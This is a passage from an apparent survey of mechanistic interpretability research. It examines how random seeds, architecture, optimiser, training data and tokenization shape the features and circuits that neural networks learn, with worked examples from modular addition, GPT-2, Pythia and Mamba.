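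During training, three to five frequencies survived and the rest faded to almost nothing. To test whether initial strength determined which frequencies survived, Ding and colleagues kept the initial vectors fixed while drawing new weights for the other layers and a new selection of training examples. They did this 50 times for each of ten sets of initial vectors. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85.

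They also changed the initial strengths directly. A frequency made much stronger than the rest survived in nearly every run, and one made much weaker rarely survived. This is good evidence that initial strength is a cause of survival, but it does not fully determine which frequencies survive. When only two frequencies started with appreciable strength, the stronger always survived, but training sometimes revived a frequency that had started near zero instead of keeping the weaker one.

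How fast a frequency grows in the first few steps also helps predict whether it survives. A linear classifier using both initial strength and early growth separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 per cent accuracy. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many survivors the test contained. Ding and colleagues also studied the modulo 59 case, which has 29 frequencies. If three to five of them survive, predicting that none does would be right for 83 to 90 per cent of frequencies.

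He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain the selection at the level of single neurons. In their trained networks, each neuron responds to one frequency, with input weights $\alpha\cos(\omega_k t+\phi)$ for the number $t$ and output weights $\beta\cos(\omega_k c+\psi)$ for the answer $c$. Suppose the neuron squares the sum of its inputs, the case for which they prove most of their results. Squaring produces the product

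$$2\cos(\omega_k a+\phi)\cos(\omega_k b+\phi) = \cos(\omega_k(a+b)+2\phi) + \cos\omega_k(a-b)$$

and its first term depends on the sum $a+b$, as the task requires. The output weights pick up this term best if $\psi = 2\phi$, and trained neurons satisfy this relation closely. At the start of training each neuron contains all the frequencies, with random strengths and phases. The frequency that combines high initial strength with a $\psi$ close to $2\phi$ grows exponentially faster than its rivals and takes over the neuron. In the earlier example with headlights and wheels, the ratio between the two initial weights stayed constant during training. Here the leader's advantage keeps growing, so a small initial difference can decide the outcome completely.

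The seed matters much less when a network has room for every frequency. He, Wang and colleagues found that the 512 neurons of a network trained on addition modulo 23 together covered all 11 frequencies. Two such networks would have the same frequencies and differ only in which neurons carry them. Ding and colleagues similarly found that more frequencies survived when they increased the number of entries per vector from 16 to 128, changing nothing else. The two studies used different designs and training recipes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. Equally good alternatives therefore lead to different features only if something, such as limited space or a penalty on large weights, prevents the network from learning them all.

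### Weak and strong universality

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits, where a circuit is a set of network components that together carry out a task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong universality, in which networks learn the same components, from weak universality, in which they use the same general algorithm but may build it from different components. Networks that add with the same method but different frequencies satisfy only the weak version.

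Chughtai and colleagues tested both versions on other groups. A group is a collection of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. They proposed an algorithm that generalises the circles by representing each element as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. A group usually has several such families of matrices, just as modular addition has several frequencies. The networks consistently learned this algorithm, but which families they learned, and in what order, varied arbitrarily between runs.

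Later work questioned whether networks even share a common algorithm. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues described networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects that seemed to work by sorting the elements into classes defined by smaller groups inside the large one. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier accounts had missed and gave a fuller description that they could verify for a large fraction of their networks. Whether weak universality holds therefore depends on how broadly one defines "the same algorithm". Even for modular addition, networks can combine the circles in more than one way, known as the clock and pizza algorithms.

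### Neurons and attention heads in language models

No one can list the equally good solutions for a language model, but some symmetries are exact. Swapping two neurons within a layer doesn't change the model's function, and neither does swapping two attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the proposition is right, the seed should determine which neuron or head does a job, but the layer that does it should vary less between seeds, because layers run in a fixed order and aren't interchangeable.

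In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds by correlating the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens of text. They compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in another, so they could find matches even if the neurons were in a different order. Only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons had close counterparts across the models. This probably underestimates how many features the models share, because several neurons can represent a feature together, as in the image networks of Li and colleagues.

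More recent studies have looked at attention heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared four seeds of a very small language model with two layers of eight heads each. All four models learned induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting "cat" after "the cat … the". A head in the first layer records which token came before each position. An induction head in the second layer then attends to the position just after an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token there. The induction heads were heads 6 and 7 in the first model, head 0 in the second, head 6 in the third, and heads 1 and 3 in the fourth. The numbering is arbitrary, because the heads could be reordered, but reordering can't explain why some models had one induction head and others had two. The induction heads were always in the second layer, and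 could hardly have been elsewhere in a two-layer model, because they rely on information from the first.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested larger models, for which the layer was not fixed in advance. They measured which components carry a piece of information by transplanting activations. The network runs once on a base input and once on a donor input that calls for a different answer. They then replace the activations of a chosen set $S$ of components in the base run with those from the donor run. The success rate $\mu_S$ is the share of cases in which the network gives the answer that the donor calls for. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set that succeeds often enough,

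$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau$.

Their simplest experiment used 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time and keep a running summary in a few hidden units. Each had six hidden units and was trained to output whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. For example, if the base is 101011 and the donor is 100011, the base has four ones and the donor three, so a successful transplant after the third symbol changes the answer from even to odd. All 30 networks were 100 per cent accurate. At a threshold of 0.9, the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Equally accurate networks therefore had circuits of different sizes, but there is no independent evidence that circuits of two and three units are equally easy to learn.

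He, Wu and colleagues then examined five language models with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained with the same recipe and differing only in their seeds. Each test sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom handed the ball to". The correct continuation is the name that occurs only once. The models were 98.9 to 99.8 per cent accurate. The table gives the best success rates for transplanting two and three heads, and the circuit sizes that follow from them.

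| Seed | Layers of the best pair | Best pair | Best three heads | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 | Size at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 8 and 10 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 49 | 8 and 10 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 81 | 8 and 10 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 343 | 8 and 10 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 777 | 8 and 9 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The heads were in similar layers in all five models. Each model has 144 heads in 12 layers, which makes 10,296 possible pairs, and exactly one pair in each model passed the threshold of 0.9. That pair always had one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, which is true of fewer than 3 per cent of the possible pairs. The pattern was noticed only after the fact, but five matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI's own GPT-2 small, which has the same design but was trained separately on other data, needed three heads,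 in layers 7 and 8. The differences in training recipe and data may therefore matter more here than the seed.

The differences in circuit size are less informative. At a threshold of 0.95 some models need two heads and others three, but at 0.9 they all need two and at 0.98 they all need three. The size can also vary as much within a single run as it does between seeds. In one of the five models, the circuit size at 0.95 went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3 and 99.2 per cent.

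### When the search for circuits creates the difference

Most circuits come from an automated search that removes connections one at a time and keeps those that seem to matter. Like sparse autoencoders, the search can give different results for the same network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using the task of copying a token from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. They ran the search three times on each of five token samples (rare, common, two groups in between and a mix), which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in all.

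The circuits differed between token groups, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with one group of tokens also improved performance on the others, which suggests that the models don't handle rare and common tokens by separate mechanisms. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same group also produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that many different sets of connections can represent the same computation, and that the search picks one of them.

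The tests can also detect real differences. In a control experiment, Makou and colleagues trained small Transformers to copy from the prompt when they saw one cue and to answer from memory when they saw another. They first disabled components to confirm that six of the models used different ones for the two rules. In these models the search found different circuits, which also differed in what they could do.

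Some studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only the connections that the search selected. Keeping the extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid that different sets of connections performed the same function.

The objection applies to most claims that two seeds learned different circuits, but only partly to the study of the five GPT-2-type models. He, Wu and colleagues tried every pair of heads instead of using a search that might stop at one of several good answers, so repeating the procedure would give the same pairs. Their results could still change with other sentences or with units smaller than a whole head. In studies that use a search, comparing two seeds fairly requires running several searches on each network, just as comparing dictionaries requires training several autoencoders.

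### What models from different seeds have in common

The four small models that Wang and colleagues studied were organised in much the same way, although different heads did the same jobs in different models. For each token in a text, they calculated a susceptibility for each of a model's 16 heads. It measures how the loss on that token changes, relative to the average loss, when small disturbances to the head's weights make the model worse overall. They then used these 16 numbers to plot the tokens in two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. In all four models, tokens of the same kind, such as word beginnings, numbers and repeated sequences, appeared in corresponding parts of the plot.

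The main visible difference between the models was in the tokens that follow a long run of spaces, which form a fin at the edge of the picture. In two of the models these tokens separated from the rest during training and later rejoined them, while in the other two they never separated. Wang and colleagues did not find out why. The general similarity is less striking than the pictures suggest, because all the heads vary together along a single direction, which accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the most closely studied model. The researchers compared the models by eye, so there is no score for how similar the four are.

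Van der Wal and colleagues compared many more runs using the PolyPythias collection. They trained linear probes to read seven kinds of information from the models' activations, including parts of speech, names, sentiment and topic. For models of the same size, the probes worked about equally well across all seeds and improved at the same stage of the models' training, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 out of 143,000.

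This is good evidence that models from different seeds contain much the same linguistic information, but not that they have the same feature directions, because rotating a model's representations doesn't change what a linear probe can recover from them. The study also measured angles between subspaces, but only between successive stages of the same run. Similar angles across seeds therefore mean that the models changed at a similar rate, not that they learned the same subspaces.

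The answers of the models agreed less than the probe results might suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, these values mean the same answer to 78 and 63 per cent of the questions. A finished model agreed with a finished model from another seed about as well as it agreed with its own earlier version at step 10,000.

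The early peak fits the proposition. Language models first learn how common each token is, whatever the seed, because nothing else reduces the loss as quickly. Later improvements can come from many patterns in the text, and the seed may affect the order in which a model learns them and how strongly it learns each one. Fehlauer and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in agreement between language models' predictions. Neither study identified the patterns on which the models differed, so this explanation remains untested.

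Occasionally a seed leads to a failed run rather than a different solution. Of the ten largest models, which have 410 million weights each, two had final accuracies far from those of the other eight. Only those two had a sudden jump in loss during training. Comparing either of them with a normal run would exaggerate the usual effect of the seed.

### The order in which networks learn images

If some examples are easier than others for every network, different seeds should learn them in the same order. If the examples are all alike, the order should vary. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tested this by training many image classifiers of the same design. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they calculated the share of $N$ networks that classify it correctly after $e$ passes through the data,

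$$\mathrm{TPa}^e(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f_i^e(x)=y\right]$$

For most images, either nearly all or nearly none of 27 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet had learned the image at any given point in training. If the networks had learned independently, about half of them would have learned a typical image when they were 50 per cent accurate.

Averaging the share over all stages of training gives a score for how early networks learn each image. The scores from two groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern design, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older and much less accurate AlexNet. Training on different random parts of a data set also gave nearly the same order on a common test set. The order also depends on the learning method. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers,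 learned CIFAR-10 in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the neural networks' order.

The common order largely disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues trained networks to classify artificial striped patches that differed only in angle and colour, with overlapping classes. It was also absent for points drawn from two heavily overlapping clouds, and for photographs with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. This matches the proposition's prediction for examples that offer no clear advantage over one another.

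Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, confirmed the common order for real labels but got a different result for shuffled ones. They used a stricter measure of agreement, which divides the number of images that all the networks classify correctly by the number that at least one does. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, five networks still agreed more than the minimum possible at their accuracy. That minimum is a weak standard, because five networks that are each 80 per cent accurate may have no correctly classified image in common. If they were independent, they would agree on about 33 per cent by this measure. Pliushch and colleagues report that agreement in their experiments also exceeded the level expected from independent networks. The two teams used different photographs and network designs, so the conflict remains unresolved.

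Pliushch and colleagues found that the order in which networks learn images is related to simple properties such as the number of distinct regions and the strength of edges. Shuffling the labels does not change these properties, and they may make some images easier to memorise. This may explain how agreement between networks could survive shuffling.

Two networks can learn to classify the same image at the same point in training from different features, such as headlights in one network and wheels in the other. Unfamiliar inputs are more likely to reveal such differences. When Hacohen and colleagues showed their 27 ImageNet networks other kinds of image, the networks agreed most on images that resembled the training photographs and least on random coloured dots, though still more often than chance.

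## Architecture, optimiser and the content of the data

Networks that differ only in their seeds share an architecture, a training method and a source of data. Changing any of these can make some features easier to learn than others, or make some features no longer useful to learn. To find out how much each one matters, researchers have to change it alone and compare the effect with that of changing only the seed.

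### How an architecture favours some features

A network's architecture limits what it can compute in a few layers. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but even a large ReLU layer can only approximate the product of two inputs with flat pieces. Attention multiplies directly, since it calculates weights from some tokens and uses them to scale values from others.

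The architecture also affects which solution training finds. In the earlier model with headlights and wheels, the one-layer and two-layer versions could both represent the even split $(3,3)$, but only the one-layer version reached it from unequal starting weights.

An architecture can also favour certain directions. If a feature has a neuron to itself, ReLU can set the feature's negative values to zero without changing the other features. No direction in the residual stream has this advantage.

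Architecture shapes a network's representation even before training. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured neighbour overlap between image networks with random weights. The overlap averaged 0.83 between two seeds of the same architecture and about 0.54 between architectures from different families. For language models, it was 0.4 to 0.8 within a family and about 0.35 between families. But training changes the neighbourhoods a great deal. The overlap between trained and untrained language models was only 0.2 to 0.4, so the initial differences between architectures do not necessarily persist.

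### Clock and pizza algorithms

Modular addition is a small example of a task where an architectural setting seems to change the solution a network learns. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained Transformers to add modulo 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers on circles, as in the solution Nanda and colleagues had found, but they differed in how they then computed the sum.

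The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers to obtain the point at the sum of their angles. The pizza algorithm only averages the two points. With $w = 2\pi k/p$ for a circle of frequency $k$, the average of the points for $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On an ordinary clock face, for example, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies towards 4, and the midpoint of 9 and 11 lies towards 10. Both pairs sum to 8 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the line through 4 and 10. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this doubling of the angle by listing the layer's outputs for all inputs, but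 did not explain how its neurons produce them.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles. The weakness also shows in the scores for each candidate answer $c$, which are

$$\cos w(a+b-c) \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

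for the clock and the pizza respectively. Zhong and colleagues reduced one network to a single circle at a time and found that the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

That network had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight. To vary this, Zhong and colleagues replaced the attention matrix $M$ with $\alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$, where $J$ is a matrix of ones. Networks with a low $\alpha$ mostly matched the pizza algorithm, and those with a high $\alpha$ mostly matched the clock. The transition was sharp and came at a higher $\alpha$ in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the growing capacity of the linear layers, which favours the pizza, while attention still supplies only one weight per pair of tokens. The result covers a minority of runs, since only 34 per cent of the one-layer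 networks arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which remainders for several small divisors determine a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to serve as divisors, so the networks use an approximation. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on it, and a few circles with different frequencies leave only one candidate. McCracken and colleagues accept that networks can carry out this scheme with different circuits.

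Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the circuits match too. They examined the inputs to the first-layer neurons in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance for a given frequency, and the points filled a disc, as the midpoints between pairs of points on a circle do, whereas a true clock would have produced a circle. An architecture that places the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of adding them produced four equally important dimensions and a torus (the surface of a ring).

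The two published networks are therefore more similar than their names suggest, but the attention setting still makes a difference. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. The value was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. A shared disc in the first layer does not explain that gap. The torus also shows that changing the architecture can change the subspace a network uses, even if the abstract algorithm stays the same.

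### How optimisers differ

An optimiser turns the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight, into a change to the weights. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient matrix $G$. Adam first divides each entry by a running estimate of its usual size. Muon, a newer optimiser for language models, factors the matrix as $G = U\Sigma V^T$, where $\Sigma$ contains the strengths of the separate directions in which $G$ acts. It then replaces $G$ with $UV^T$, which makes all the strengths equal.

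For example, let

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

This matrix has strength 3 along $(1,1)$ and strength 1 along $(1,-1)$, and gradient descent keeps that ratio. Muon gives both directions strength 1. Adam's first step replaces every entry with 1, which leaves strength 2 along $(1,1)$ and none along $(1,-1)$. Adam's step also depends on the choice of axes, because it treats each entry separately. Rotating the neurons would only rotate the steps of gradient descent and Muon.

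In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of this difference in trained networks. They used each optimiser to train two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a small Vision Transformer, and used Muon and Adam to train GPT-2-type language models. The networks trained with Muon performed better on corrupted images and text and adapted better to new tasks. Their hidden activations also had a higher effective rank, so they spread information over more directions.

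Ruan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each class has one feature of its own and one that it shares with related classes. They prove that Muon learns the two in more equal proportions than Adam or gradient descent does. The experiments and the proof concern how evenly networks use their features, and don't establish whether a network trained with Muon has features that a network trained with Adam lacks. Testing that would require matching features between the two networks and comparing the result with matches between networks trained from different seeds.

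### Periodic numbers and separable remainders

The best controlled test of architecture, optimiser and data together is Fu, Zhou and colleagues' *Convergent Evolution* (2026), which studies how language models represent numbers. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million weights on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using a tokenizer that gave each number from 0 to 999 its own token. A language model first replaces each token with a vector of adjustable numbers, called its embedding, and the study examined these embeddings.

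Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of the number $n$, with $N = 1000$ numbers in all. To find repeating patterns, Fu and colleagues calculated

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}}\sum_{n=0}^{999} e^{-2\pi i\nu n}\,e(n)$$

for each frequency $\nu$. A peak in $\lVert F_\nu\rVert^2$ at $\nu = 1/10$ means that some part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every language model they examined, including Transformers, recurrent networks and the older word vectors GloVe and FastText. They also appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no network at all.

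Fu and colleagues tested whether networks with periodic spectra represent the remainder of each number $n$ modulo $T$, which is its last digit when $T = 10$. They used linear probes to predict the remainder, and some networks with clear spectral peaks scored close to zero. The scores are Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100, so 0 means chance and 100 means perfect. For $T = 10$, guessing is right 10 per cent of the time, so a score of 85.4 corresponds to 86.9 per cent accuracy.

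The explanation lies in the difference between the average embedding of each remainder and the spread around that average. Let $C_r$ be the set of numbers with remainder $r$, $\mu_r$ the average of their embeddings and $\mu$ the average of all embeddings. The between-class and within-class scatter matrices are

$$S_B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r}(\mu_r-\mu)(\mu_r-\mu)^T, \qquad S_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}\sum_{n\in C_r}(e(n)-\mu_r)(e(n)-\mu_r)^T$$

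At the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$, the factor $e^{-2\pi i\nu n}$ is the same for all numbers with the same remainder. The Fourier sum at these frequencies therefore depends only on the class averages. If $\Phi_T$ is the total power at these frequencies, then

$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the variance in all directions. If $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the class averages coincide and a probe fitted by logistic regression can do no better than chance. But a large $\Phi_T$ only shows that the averages are far apart. It contains no information about $S_W$.

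Fu and colleagues illustrate this with embeddings that consist of a single number,

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

where $r$ is the last digit of $n$ and $m$ the number formed by the other digits, so that 347 has $r=7$ and $m=34$. Take $A=5$. If $B=0.03$, the numbers ending in 0 lie between 0 and 2.97, those ending in 1 between 5 and 7.97, and so on. The classes never overlap, and a linear probe can identify every last digit. If $B=50$, the embeddings lie in the ordinary order of the numbers, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 again and again. A linear probe can cut the line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, so it is right for at most 10.9 per cent of the numbers. The between-class variance is 206.25 in both cases, so the power at period 10 and its multiples is the same too. The within-class variance rises from 0.75 to about 2 million.

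With many dimensions, a probe can use any direction $v$ along which the classes separate well, and the best achievable ratio is

$$\max_v \frac{v^T S_B v}{v^T S_W v}$$

A network can have large differences between class averages and still score badly if those differences lie along directions in which each class is widely spread.

The probes also show that information can be present without being linearly separable. In the standard Transformer, kappa was 85.4 for remainders modulo 10 but only 63.5 modulo 5. The last digit determines the remainder modulo 5, but a linear probe for that remainder has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 in the same region, and their representations may lie far apart.

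### Results by architecture and optimiser

Fu and colleagues compared a Transformer with three recurrent networks, which process a text in order and keep a running summary of it. Two of these, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, are recent designs that update the summary linearly with each token. The third, the LSTM, dates from 1997 and updates it nonlinearly. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. The table gives kappa for remainders modulo 10.

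| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not tested | near 0 |

All of these networks had peaks at the same periods. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times smaller. Its within-class variance was 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest.

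A lack of depth does not seem to explain the LSTM's failure, because versions with 4 and 12 layers both failed. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised kappa to 39 and reduced the unevenness from 8,569 to 1,048, so recurrence itself is not the obstacle. Fu and colleagues do not explain how residual connections help, but the connections may give the training signal a more direct route back to the embeddings.

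Besides being recurrent, the LSTM differed from the other networks by having 232 million weights instead of about 318 million, lacking their normalisation layers, and using dropout. The experiment with residual connections changed only one component, so it is better evidence about cause than the comparison between the LSTM and the Transformer.

No optimiser was best for every architecture. Muon raised kappa for the Transformer by 13.3 points and lowered it for Mamba-2 by 3.4. Muon affected the embeddings indirectly, because it updated only the weight matrices in the layers above them and AdamW updated the embeddings. Each optimiser was tested with only one set of learning rates, so other rates might change the ranking.

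Some of these gaps may reflect how fast a network learns rather than what it eventually learns. Kappa rose smoothly throughout the Transformer's training. Fu and colleagues also probed eight published language models, two of them Mamba models, and found a kappa modulo 10 of at least 99.4 in all of them, even in GPT-2 with 124 million weights.

### Results by training data

To test the role of the data, Fu and colleagues kept the Transformer and Muon but removed particular kinds of information. In one condition they replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other documents, which preserved the natural sequence of the numbers but broke their link with the surrounding words. In another they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs. In other conditions they left the text unchanged and restricted which tokens could influence one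 another.

| Condition | Kappa modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text, context of 1,024 tokens | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in each context | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers in each context | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number in each context | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | chance |

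The spectrum was nearly identical in every condition. Resampling leaves nothing to learn about a number except its frequency, so frequency alone is enough to produce the peaks. Separable remainders require information about the text around a number. When each context held only one number, the network could learn only from the surrounding words and reached 45.0. After swapping, it could learn mainly from other numbers and reached 28.8. Both kinds of information seem to contribute, but the two conditions are not exact opposites because swapping also surrounds each number with misleading words.

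The separable features may also be useful to the network. When Fu and colleagues trained the original and resampled models further on addition with six and nine digits, the original learned much faster. But resampling destroyed everything else the model could have learned about numbers, so the comparison does not show that remainders caused the advantage. When they trained Transformers on addition from scratch, the tokenizer largely determined whether separable remainders appeared.

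### Matching features between architectures

These probes test for one kind of feature researchers chose in advance. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared features more broadly, using sparse autoencoders on the Transformer Pythia-160M and a Mamba model with 130 million weights. The two models had the same tokenizer and training text. Each layer of each model had its own autoencoder with 24,576 latents. For every Pythia latent, Wang and colleagues found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens.

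They also measured how high the correlations were when the architecture stayed the same. One baseline compared two Pythia models trained with different seeds, and the other compared two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model.

| Comparison with Pythia-160M | Mean highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Same model, new autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

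The average similarity between Pythia latents and their best matches in a second Pythia model, trained from a different seed, was 0.05 below the limit set by the tool. When the matches came from Mamba, which has a different architecture, the average was only another 0.02 lower. For more than 60 per cent of the Pythia latents, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model. But neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures.

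The gap of 0.02 probably understates the effect of architecture. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, so each latent had twice as many possible partners in Mamba, which raises the best correlation somewhat. The highest correlations also came mostly from simple latents that respond to a single word or punctuation mark, which any language model with the same tokenizer receives directly as input. Latents for more complex patterns usually had correlations of 0.3 to 0.8, both between seeds and between architectures.

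Wang and colleagues also found similar circuits in Mamba and Transformers. Mamba has no attention heads, but its induction circuit follows the same two steps as a Transformer's. In layer 17, a short convolution combines a token with the one before it, and the network stores the result one position later than it needs to, for unknown reasons.

More recent comparisons do not measure the effects of seed and architecture on the same scale, or they change several things at once. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared Mamba-130m with the smaller Pythia-70m by the overlap between the sets of tokens that activate each latent. He reports that 99.98 per cent of Mamba features lie near the upper end of the alignment scale and calls this preliminary support for universality. A figure so close to the maximum leaves little room to detect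 an effect of architecture, and interpreting it would require the same measurement on two models that differ only in seed.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks for differences between models instead of matches. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once, so a shared feature gets a single latent with a direction in each model. The paper's version also reserves some latents for each model alone. In a comparison of two language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, it found a Qwen latent that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. These features more plausibly come from the training data than from the architecture. The share of exclusive latents doesn't measure how different the models are, because the researchers set it in advance, at 5 per cent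 in the main example. Applying the same method to two copies of one model trained from different seeds would show how many exclusive latents appear without any difference in design or data.

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, apply small filters across the picture, while Vision Transformers let distant parts of the picture exchange information from the first layer. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found with CKA that networks of the same kind resemble one another more than they resemble networks of the other kind. The Transformers formed a tight group even though some had learned from labels and others from captions, which is evidence that architecture affects how similar networks are. But training objectives also differed between the convolutional networks and the Transformers, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

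### Architecture compared with the seed

Whether architecture matters more than the seed depends on the architectures and on the stage of training. Before training, changing an image network's architecture family lowers neighbour overlap far more than changing its seed does. After training on the same text, Pythia and Mamba differ only slightly more than two Pythia models do. In Hacohen and colleagues' results on the order in which networks learn images, ResNet-50 matched DenseNet almost as closely as it matched other ResNet-50 networks, but it matched the much older AlexNet less closely.

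Similarity scores on a common scale can still mislead if the networks being compared differ in more than the factor being studied. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared image networks that were pre-trained with one of two methods, DINO or MAE, and then trained to identify birds. Similarity was about 0.89 between two seeds and about 0.80 between the two methods. However, the two seeds affected only the bird training, which both networks began with the same pre-trained weights. The networks from different methods began it with different weights, so their lower score may partly reflect a different pre-training seed.

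Fu and colleagues averaged kappa over repeated fits of the probe but did not measure how much it varies between separate pre-training runs. The fall from 72.1 for the Transformer to chance for the LSTM is probably too large for the seed to explain, but the 3.4-point difference between the two optimisers on Mamba-2 might be no larger than the difference between two runs with the same optimiser.

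## Tokenization

A language model reads text as tokens and is trained to predict text one token at a time. Two models with different tokenizers therefore receive different inputs and solve different prediction tasks, even if their training text is the same.

### Units to read and units to predict

The tokenizers of Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 have single tokens for multi-digit numbers, while those of Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split every number into digits. Given "347 + 231 =", a model with whole-number tokens reads four tokens and has to produce 578 in one forward pass (one run through its layers). A model with digit tokens reads eight tokens and produces the answer in three passes, each of which can use the digits already produced.

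The training loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For the answer 578, the loss is $-\log p(578)$ with whole-number tokens and

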